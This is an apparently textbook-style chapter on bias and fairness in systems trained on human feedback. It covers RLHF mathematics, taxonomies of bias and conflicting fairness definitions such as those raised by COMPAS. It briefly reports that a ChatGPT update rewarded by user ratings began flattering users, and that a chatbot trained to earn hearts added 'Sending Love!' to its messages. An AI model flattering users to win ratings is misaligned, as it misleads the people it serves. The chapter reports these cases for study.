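# Bias and fairness in machine learning systems that learn from human feedback

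## How machines learn from human feedback, and how that can be unfair

Many computer systems learn from people's reactions to them. The developer of a chatbot pays people to compare its answers, and a video site records what visitors watch and skip. A training program then adjusts the system to produce more of what people seemed to want. *Human feedback* means any signal from people that is used this way.

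Developers train systems on human feedback when they cannot write the goal down. No formula exists for a helpful answer, for example. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. This raises questions of fairness because people disagree about what is acceptable, and because the people who give the feedback are often not the people affected by the result.

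The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", the work that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Other parts include training the model to imitate good answers and having it practise on problems that a computer can mark. AI models now supply much of the feedback that once only people could give, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

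### Kinds of feedback

The classic form of feedback is the paid comparison, in which a *rater*, a person who judges outputs for use in training, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle, while an early Anthropic scale had eight points and no tie. Developers usually reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Raters can also score a single response, such as from one to five, though Lambert finds that developers commonly train on comparisons.

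Users supply feedback too, often without meaning to. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were and rewrote the bad ones. The team also collected thumbs up and down, heart reactions and written comments from live conversations, and recorded whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes. It tried all of these as training signals but in the end used only thumbs up and continued conversation to help select training examples.

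Writing and coding assistants produce another kind of feedback. Users correct drafts they dislike, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats those corrections as feedback that deployment produces without extra effort. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain train a model at the code editor Cursor on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions, in a service that handles over 400 million requests a day.

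Such signals are easy to collect, but they only indirectly measure what a developer wants to know. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta team trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart. Users gave one to about 0.1 per cent of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. When the team trained a chatbot strongly to earn hearts, it began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!". The heart predictor also gave some proper refusals low scores, since people seldom reward a refusal even when it is right.

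### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF in its standard form has three steps. Lambert takes them from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022.

Developers start with a language model that only continues text. They first train it on examples of questions with good answers, around 10,000 in the early recipe, until it answers questions instead of extending them. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference model*, the fixed starting point for later training.

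Next comes the *reward model*, which gives each response a number meant to predict how much people would prefer it. InstructGPT's raters judged responses to about 33,000 prompts. To get from their choices to numbers, developers assume the *Bradley–Terry model*. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The assumption is that a rater prefers $y$ with probability

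$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Only differences count: adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. Training then looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If $y^+$ is the response a rater chose and $y^-$ the one the rater turned down, the quantity to minimise is

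$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

This loss does not depend on who the rater was. Halpern and colleagues note that the usual procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of one shared truth. That is harmless when raters disagree by accident, but when they disagree because they want different things, it is a choice that favors some of them over others.

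In the last step the language model itself changes. Reinforcement learning calls it the *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this would drive the policy toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

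$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets the price of distance. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it chase reward. (Halpern and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse, so in their formulas a large $\beta$ means a weak restraint.)

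This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put this $\pi^*$ back into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula gives the direction in which it pulls.

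Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to visit a museum, and the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Answer A is short, and answer B is longer because it also explains where the step-free entrance is. Four raters in five prefer A, so the Bradley–Terry rewards differ by $\ln 4$, about 1.39. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives A 80 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' split. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds are squared to 16 to 1, and A appears 94 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the odds are 256 to 1, and B appears only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response that the reference model never gives stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it.

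Two variants of the method are common in the literature. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimal policy above to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the reward scores but has the policy write several responses to the same prompt. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for the extra network that older algorithms used to estimate the expected reward. Nie and colleagues began with an online version of DPO and switched to GRPO because users engaged more with the resulting chatbot.

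A recommender system, which selects videos, products or posts, can learn without raters. In the simplest design, a log records whether the user clicked ($s = 1$) or did not click ($s = 0$) on each item shown. A model predicts the probability $p$ of a click, and training minimises $-[\,s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,]$ over the log. The system then shows the items with the highest $p$. An item that is never shown collects no clicks, so the log contains no evidence of how users would have responded to it.

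### Two meanings of bias

Statisticians and critics of technology often mean different things by "bias." In statistics, bias is systematic error, which makes estimates too high or too low on average. Collecting more of the same data does not correct it. In the social sense, bias is an unjustified disadvantage to a group of people. Either kind of bias can occur without the other.

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT is a nearly pure example of systematic error. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI judged that they had probably made the problem worse. The ratings therefore overstated the quality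 of agreeable answers. OpenAI's account does not suggest that this error affected one group of users more than another.

The museum answers show social bias without statistical bias. If four people in five prefer the short answer, a reward model that records this preference contains no error. People who use wheelchairs still lose the one detail they needed, and being outnumbered is a poor justification for that. The model would be statistically biased, however, if its target were how well an answer serves the person asking, because the 80 per cent figure would then be a biased estimate for wheelchair users. Whether a reward model is statistically biased therefore depends on what its number is supposed to measure, which is partly a question about values.

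The two kinds of bias often occur together. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) placed "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of otherwise identical answers, and reward models trained on public preference data favoured one version over the other. These words don't affect the quality of the answer, so the preference is an error that depends on the stated gender.

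### Allocation, portrayal and service

Unfair treatment by these systems takes several forms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

*Unequal allocation* means that a system gives people in one group fewer opportunities or goods without good reason. For example, a program might learn to mark essays from the marks of human teachers. Grammar and choice of words give clues to a pupil's background, and some teachers mark pupils down for that background. A program that predicts such marks accurately will repeat the prejudice, and the pupils' grades will affect which schools and jobs are open to them.

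*Demeaning portrayal* can do harm even when no one loses a job or a loan. For example, developers have trained programs on people's ratings to rank faces by attractiveness, and the programs favoured lighter skin. The ranking itself is harmful because it presents darker skin as a defect.

*Worse service* means that a system works less well for some users. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course text, illustrates this with an imagined assistant that helps scientists review conference papers. A senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word reviews, while a postdoctoral researcher with a 60-hour week writes 400 words at midnight. The difference in length comes from how much free time they have, but the developers assume that longer reviews are more thorough and collect more of their training data from the professor. The assistant becomes good at helping people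 who write like the professor, and its suggestions suit the postdoc badly.

The formal definitions of fairness conflict on how large a gap in grades or in quality of help counts as unfair.

### From people to the system and back

The same text divides the path of feedback into four stages. Developers first choose whom to ask and what to record. They then choose a model of preference, such as Bradley–Terry, to fit to the answers. Next, they combine many people's answers into one objective, giving equal weight to each person or, more often by default, to each answer, which gives more influence to people who answer more. Finally, they decide when the finished system should follow people's stated wishes and when it should override them. A group can be disadvantaged at any stage. The imaginary postdoc is disadvantaged at the first, and stops using the assistant after a few poor suggestions, so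 the next round of data includes even less of that person's work.

Meta repeatedly retrained its chatbot characters using logged conversations with users. Nie and colleagues count fifteen versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch. After each release, the team sampled from millions of conversations, using filters and quotas it chose. No character could account for more than 3 per cent of the sample, and the team monitored region and language to keep the mix close to that of actual traffic or to a target it had set. Annotators compared and rewrote replies. The team trained reward models on the comparisons, then used those models to train a new chatbot, which it tested on a random share of users, typically a tenth, for a week. Seven of the eight post-launch versions raised engagement. Those figures are averages over all users in the test, and an average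 can rise while the service gets worse for a small group.

The users who stayed then produced the conversations for the next sample. At Cursor, the interval is far shorter because Jackson and colleagues release new models throughout the day and train on the responses.

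## Taxonomies of bias and the points where it enters

A decision at any stage, from the choice of raters to the release of the product, can give a group of users worse service, and the result often looks the same from outside. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with two invented cases. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. The researcher adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. A co-worker uses scores that people gave to earlier candidates to build a model that predicts from résumés who would make a good laboratory technician. The model rates women as less suitable. Adding more women to the data doesn't help, because the people who gave the scores had marked women down, and the scores in the new records are biased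 in the same way.

Classifications of bias are meant to help people tell such cases apart before they spend money on the wrong repair.

### Three ways to sort biases

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) sorts biases by when they arise. *Pre-existing bias* exists in society, or in the people who commission and build a system, before the system is built. *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the machine or the method. For example, a flight-booking screen that fits only a few flights disadvantages all those ranked lower. *Emergent bias* appears only in use, when the users differ from the people the designers had in mind or when society has changed since the system was designed. The scheme helps developers decide when to check for bias, since checking only before release will miss emergent bias. It fits less well when a developer keeps retraining a chatbot on its users'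 reactions, because a bias that emerges among the users of one version is pre-existing for the next.

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) classifies bias around that cycle. It places nineteen types of bias on three arrows, which run from data to algorithm, from algorithm to user, and from user back to data. An unrepresentative sample belongs on the first arrow, and the habit of clicking on whatever a search engine puts first belongs on the second. Self-selection, as when a candidate's keenest supporters are the most likely to answer a poll, belongs on the third. Hearts from Meta's chatbot users have the same weakness, since the people who press the button may differ from those who don't. This arrangement suits systems that learn from their own logs, such as a search engine that treats clicks as a sign of quality and so keeps its top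 results at the top whether or not they are good.

Suresh and Guttag follow a single pass through the process, from the state of the world to the use of the finished model, and name seven sources of harm. Their list is the most useful of the three for finding a fault in one version of a system. They mainly considered predictive models, such as classifiers of faces or loan applicants, so the two right-hand columns below extend their list to feedback training. *Pre-training* is the stage in which a language model learns to continue text, before any human feedback.

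| Source | How the harm arises | Stage of feedback training | Counterpart there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | The world as it is, or was, leads to a harmful model even if the data record it perfectly | Pre-training; raters' own views | The starting model has absorbed stereotypes, or raters sincerely hold them |
| Representation | The data contain too little about some of the people the system will serve | Choice of raters, prompts and responses | Hardly any raters or prompts come from one group of users |
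| Measurement | The recorded label is a poor stand-in for what matters, or a poorer one for some groups | Recording of feedback | A click or a hurried comparison stands in for how much an answer helped |
| Aggregation | One model covers groups for whom the same input calls for different outputs | Fitting of the reward model | One reward model serves people who disagree |
| Learning | The training objective or type of model widens gaps in performance | Fitting of the reward model; reinforcement learning | A weak penalty (small $\beta$) turns a majority's preference into almost the only answer |
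| Evaluation | The test data or the score do not reflect the people who will use the system | Testing | A good average hides a group that the new version serves worse |
| Deployment | People use the model for something other than its intended purpose | Use | A school marks essays with a reward model meant for ranking chatbot replies |

Representation bias can occur even in a perfect sample. Suresh and Guttag give the example of medical data on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5 per cent are pregnant. Even if the researchers sample this group fairly, a model will have little data on pregnancy to learn from. The responses used in feedback training are also a sample. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that after reinforcement learning a policy may produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. The reward model then scores kinds of text that no rater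 has judged.

Measurement bias is harder to see, because the data can look complete. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) explain in *Measurement and Fairness* that a quality such as a teacher's effectiveness can't be observed directly, so it has to be inferred from things that can, using assumptions that may be wrong. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and its data use arrests as a stand-in for crime. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Helpfulness is just as hard to observe as criminality, and raters' choices are only a stand-in for it. Lambert considers a preference for long or heavily formatted answers fairly easy to detect and correct in preference data. A preference for flattery is harder to detect and correct, because developers usually haven't thought to mention it in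 their instructions to raters.

### One symptom, several causes

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on comparisons made by twenty raters, all from the south of England. In much of the north, "tea" can mean the evening meal. After release, northern users complain that when they ask for a tea idea, the assistant suggests scones instead of something like a pasta dish.

The obvious explanation is representation bias, because the rater pool contains no northerners and the prompts contain little northern English. The remedy is to recruit northern raters and collect prompts in northern English.

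Suppose instead that the developer collects thousands of prompts from northern users but still sends them to the same twenty people. The raters read "tea" in their own way and choose the answer about scones. This is measurement bias, because the label records which answer would suit the rater, while the developer treats it as the answer that would suit the user. Suresh and Guttag write the process as a chain of functions, in which $s$ selects the sample and $t$ turns the quality of interest into a recorded label. Collecting more data changes $s$ but not $t$, so it only increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer, as in the hiring case. The developer has to change who labels the data or what the labellers know. One team that studied the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the same community to interpret them, who could recognise that an apparently aggressive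 line was a lyric by a local rapper.

Now suppose that the pool includes northerners and that each rater judges the answers as if he or she had asked the question. Of the southern raters, 80 per cent prefer the scones, and of the northern raters, 80 per cent prefer the pasta. If northerners supply a tenth of the comparisons, the overall share for the scones is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74,$$

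and the Bradley–Terry reward for the scones is higher by $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or about 1.05. The developer recruits more northerners until they supply half of the comparisons. The share for the scones falls to 0.5, the two rewards become equal, and the assistant has no preference between an afternoon snack and a dinner, which is wrong for both groups. Every label is accurate and both groups are well represented. The fault is aggregation bias: the words of the prompt are identical, so $r(x,y)$ cannot differ between the two kinds of user. The reward model needs some other clue to who is asking, or the assistant needs to learn to ask which meal the user means.

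As with the museum answers, a weaker penalty can worsen the bias even if the raters and the reward model stay the same. This is learning bias, and the remedy is to change the training objective. If northerners supply a tenth of the comparisons and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 cuts the share of pasta suggestions from 26 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

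The bias may also have entered before anyone collected feedback. If tea is nearly always a drink in the text the model first learned from, the reference model may rarely suggest a meal, say once in a thousand times. Even if raters then favour the pasta by four to one, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ suggests it only about four times in a thousand. Insofar as the text accurately reflects a written culture that favours southern usage, this is historical bias, and the developer has to change the text or the example answers the model is trained on next.

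Evaluation bias can hide an assistant's bad answers, though it does not cause them. If the assistant handles 90 per cent of southern requests well and 50 per cent of northern ones, and northerners are a tenth of users, the overall figure is 86 per cent. Separate figures for each group would expose the gap. Suresh and Guttag report that dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of two common face-recognition test sets, so the overall results did not reveal how badly commercial products performed on their faces. Averages can also hide biases that run in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models preferred text that went against stereotypes on race and religion, but stereotypical text on gender and profession. Added together, the two tendencies gave a bias score near zero.

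Deployment bias would enter if a care home in Leeds used the assistant to take residents' meal orders and staff passed the orders to the kitchen unread. The assistant would be no worse than before, but a misunderstanding would now leave a resident without dinner. The simplest remedy is for staff to check the orders.

The developer can test several of these explanations with little work. Northern speakers can rejudge a sample of the comparisons that came from northern prompts. If they reject the recorded choices, the problem is in the labels. If they agree with the choices and the model still does badly on such prompts, more data may help. If northern and southern raters keep disagreeing about an identical prompt, a larger pool won't resolve the disagreement. If the reference model almost never gives the answer that northerners want, the developer should look at the earlier stages of training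 first.

### How well the classifications hold up

Real cases do not fit these categories neatly, and Suresh and Guttag say that the categories are not mutually exclusive. They count raters' prejudice as measurement bias. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives it a separate category, "annotator bias", but calls it historical bias when the labels come from past decisions, such as a bank's old loan approvals. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead divides the field into systemic, statistical and human bias. The same name can also have different meanings. Mehrabi and colleagues use "aggregation bias" for false conclusions about individuals drawn from a whole population, which is broader than fitting one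 model to groups that need different ones.

Overlap between categories matters little to a developer who uses them as a list of places to look, since a fault can have two causes and need two fixes. It is a bigger problem for anyone trying to estimate what share of the harm comes from raters.

A list of causes also doesn't show how large each one's effect is, which has to be measured by experiment. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared more than 780 saved versions of language models from successive points in training, including models pre-trained on 25 different data mixtures. Social biases appeared very early in pre-training, and their overall level then stayed stable, though some types shifted slightly later. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that reward models' inherited leanings persisted when the researchers varied the source and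 amount of preference data. A developer who noticed such a leaning might well blame the raters, but replacing them would have little effect.

These results concern stereotypes and values, so they do not rule out raters as a source of other faults. OpenAI, for example, linked ChatGPT's flattery partly to users' ratings. Some other proposed human causes have not yet been properly tested. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while judging may shift their choices, that the reward model may learn this shift, and that optimisation may then amplify it, but it presents this sequence only as plausible and testable.

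The classifications are worth keeping because they supply the hypotheses for such tests. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports that attempts to reduce bias often just enforce one arbitrarily chosen measure of fairness, and that researchers have begun to call for a systematic look at the design choices behind a model instead. A measure of fairness can show that northern users get worse answers, but not whether to hire raters, rewrite the instructions or change $\beta$. Suresh and Guttag claim only this diagnostic use for their own list, and they decline to attach a checklist of remedies in case readers take it for a complete set of solutions. Finding a fault also doesn't settle who is to blame for it, since the developer chose the raters whose labels may be at fault. The philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) treats the location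 of a bias and the responsibility for it as separate questions.

Whether something counts as a fault depends on what the system ought to do. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, describe more than forty sources of bias but define bias as systematic error. Their definition excludes real, correctly measured differences between groups, however unfair, and therefore much of what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. Hellström and colleagues give the example of a bank that makes prejudiced decisions about loans. A model that predicts whether the bank will approve an application should reproduce the prejudice, because its predictions would otherwise be wrong, but a model that advises the bank on whom to approve should not, even though both could learn from the same records.

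*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that how representative raters need to be depends on which of three roles they play. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or hold some authority of their own to decide how the system behaves. InstructGPT illustrates the first role. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and when hiring raters they treated 75 per cent agreement with their own judgments as a soft minimum. Coyne argues that complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced when raters have that role. If raters provide evidence of what the public thinks, the pool should mirror the public. If they are meant to spot harms, a varied pool matters more than a proportional one, because sometimes only the people exposed to a harm can foresee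 it. If raters hold authority, they hold it largely because they represent everyone else, so an unrepresentative pool loses its claim to decide.

The twenty southern raters may therefore be the right pool for a developer who wants an assistant that shares the tastes of its own southern staff. Northern users could still object, but they would be objecting to that aim.

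## Competing definitions of fairness and why they conflict

Two developers can agree on a system's purpose and still disagree about whether it is fair, because each wants a different statistic to be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of such definitions of fairness, mostly for *classifiers*, programs that sort cases into categories.

Suppose a website lets users report comments. Moderators label each reported comment abusive or harmless, and the developer trains a classifier on these labels to remove abusive comments automatically. Let $Y=1$ if the moderators label a comment abusive and $Y=0$ if they label it harmless. Let $\hat Y=1$ if the classifier removes the comment, and let $G$ be the writer's group, the protected attribute. "Positive" means only that the value is 1, so a true positive is an abusive comment that the classifier removes, and a false positive is a harmless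 comment that it removes.

### Definitions that compare groups

*Demographic parity* requires the classifier to remove the same share of comments from every group, whatever their labels:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid G=b).$$

The moral idea behind demographic parity is that groups have an equal claim to the good in question. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* gives the usual defence, that individual differences in ability and ambition should cancel out between large groups, so a lasting gap in outcomes suggests an earlier injustice. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it lends to the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay loans at different rates,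 even a perfect prediction of who will repay violates demographic parity.

Their alternative, *equalized odds*, compares only people with the same outcome:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

With $y=1$, this makes the true positive rates equal, and with $y=0$, it makes the false positive rates (FPR) equal. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of abusive comments that the classifier misses, is one minus the true positive rate. *Equal opportunity* is a weaker version that applies only to people whose outcome merits the good decision. For loans, these are the people who would repay, so the criterion equalises true positive rates. On the website, they are the writers of harmless comments, so it equalises false positive rates instead, a difference that often causes confusion.

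Equalized odds reflects the idea that no group should bear more than its share of a system's mistakes. Many people find this intuitive, but *Relative notions of fairness* calls it the hardest of the main criteria to derive from a moral principle. One reason is that the two kinds of error differ in moral weight. A court wrongs a defendant by jailing them when they would not have reoffended. If it releases someone who does reoffend, the harm falls on the public and depends mainly on the number of such errors, much less on how they are divided between groups.

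*Calibration* concerns scores. Most classifiers compute a score $S$ between 0 and 1 and act when it passes a threshold. The score is calibrated within groups if, for every score $s$ and every group $g$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\, G=g) = s.$$

Among comments that score 0.7, moderators would then have labelled 70 per cent abusive in each group. *Predictive parity* makes a similar demand of the final decision:

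$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1,\, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1,\, G=b).$$

This probability is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), here the share of removed comments that moderators had labelled abusive. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If the threshold is 0.5, and the removed comments all score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the groups' PPVs are 0.9 and 0.6.

Both criteria rest on the moral idea that a score or decision should mean the same thing no matter who it is about. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that if a score means different things for different groups, the people who use it have a reason to treat those groups differently. But calibration protects people only weakly. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the same textbook, ordinary training often produces calibration,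 so requiring it may change little. A model can be calibrated even if it predicts accurately for one group but gives everyone in the other group that group's average outcome.

### Definitions that compare individuals

A group can have fair averages while some of its members receive arbitrary treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore define *individual fairness* as the similar treatment of similar people. Let $d(x,y)$ be the distance between two people in the respects that matter for the task, let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of the possible decisions about $x$, and let $D$ measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The condition is

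$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y).$$

If two comments are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of removal may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A fixed threshold breaks this rule because it removes a comment that scores just above it and keeps a nearly identical one that scores just below. The classifier therefore has to make some decisions partly at random.

The difficulty is choosing $d$. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Without a defensible $d$, the definition requires little more than consistency. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of an employer who considers applicants similar if they would accept similarly low pay. Dwork and colleagues also prove that treating similar people similarly guarantees demographic parity, or equal group outcomes, only when the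 two groups are close under $d$.

*Counterfactual fairness* compares a person with the same person in an imagined world. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that

$$P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x,\, G=a) = P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow b}(U)=y \mid X=x,\, G=a)$$

for every possible output $y$. Here $X$ is what the system knows about the person and $U$ stands for background factors that the group does not influence. The subscript $G\leftarrow b$ means that the analyst sets the group to $b$ and lets everything that depends on it change too. To check the condition, the analyst infers $U$ from the person's record, changes the group, recalculates the rest and compares the predictions. The moral idea is that belonging to a group should not cause a person to receive a different decision, even indirectly.

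Deleting a protected attribute from the data can make a system less fair. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges them. In a simple linear model, the insurer can correct this by including race, which separates the preference for red associated with race from the preference associated with aggressive driving.

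The method depends on knowing what causes what. Weerts (2021), in *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that data alone cannot establish this and that different causal assumptions can lead to different conclusions about fairness. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the analyst must choose which imagined worlds to compare. For a comment, the analyst could imagine the same words written by someone from another group, or the words the same writer would have used after growing up in that group. A classifier that penalises a dialect might pass the first test, where the words stay the same, but fail the second, where the dialect may change.

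American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people worse because of their group, from *disparate impact*, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Demographic parity is the fairness definition closest to a test for disparate impact, but enforcing it with a separate threshold for each group explicitly uses group membership, which invites a complaint of disparate treatment. *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, describes a coordinated federal effort to remove disparate impact from regulations. Many state laws retain it, however, and so does the Civil Rights Act for hiring, as Burrows (2026) points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

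### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose the website has 1,000 reported comments from each of two groups. Moderators have labelled 500 of group A's comments and 200 of group B's as abusive, so the *base rates* are 50 and 20 per cent. The developer wants the classifier to have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

In group A, the classifier removes 400 of the 500 abusive comments. These must make up 80 per cent of its removals, so it removes 500 comments in all, including 100 of the 500 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. In group B, it removes 160 of the 200 abusive comments and 40 of the 800 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The classifier is therefore four times as likely to remove a harmless comment from group A as one from group B.

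The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let $p$ be a group's base rate. True positives make up a share $(1-\text{FNR})\,p$ of the group's comments. By the definition of PPV, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false positives for each true positive. Dividing the share of false positives by the share of harmless comments, $1-p$, gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

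If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates can differ only because of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is each group's base rate. This ratio is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which accounts for the fourfold gap in false positive rates. A different algorithm can't close the gap while PPV, FNR and the base rates stay fixed.

The developer could keep the PPV at 0.8 and reduce group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent, but the classifier would miss 80 per cent of the abuse in group A. The developer could not raise group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent at that PPV, because the rate would be only 6.25 per cent even if the classifier caught all of group B's abuse. The developer could instead give up predictive parity and set both error rates to 20 per cent in both groups. In group B, the classifier would remove 160 abusive comments and 160 harmless ones, so half of its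 removals would be mistakes.

Demographic parity also forces errors. If the classifier has to remove 35 per cent of the comments from each group, it must leave at least 150 abusive comments from group A and remove at least 150 harmless ones from group B, however accurate it is. *Classification* proves more generally that when base rates differ, no two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups can hold at once, except in extreme cases such as a classifier that never errs or one whose output is unrelated to the label.

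These conflicts became widely known through COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated.

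Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the formula above and applied it to the Florida data, in which 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended. With those base rates, a program with predictive parity could not also have equal error rates. The gap in error rates can still cause harm. If high-risk defendants receive the maximum sentence and all others the minimum, the gap between the groups' average sentences among people who do not reoffend equals the difference between their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. Criminal history did not fully explain the gap in the ratings. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after adjustment for age,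 sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for scores, without a threshold. They asked for calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people with $Y=1$, and the same average in both groups for people with $Y=0$. Call these averages $u$ and $v$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so each group must satisfy

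$$p\,u + (1-p)\,v = p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-u).$$

If $u$ and $v$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when $u=1$ and $v=0$. Prediction is then perfect, with every positive case scoring 1 and every negative case scoring 0. Otherwise, all three conditions can be met only if the base rates are equal.

### Living with the conflict

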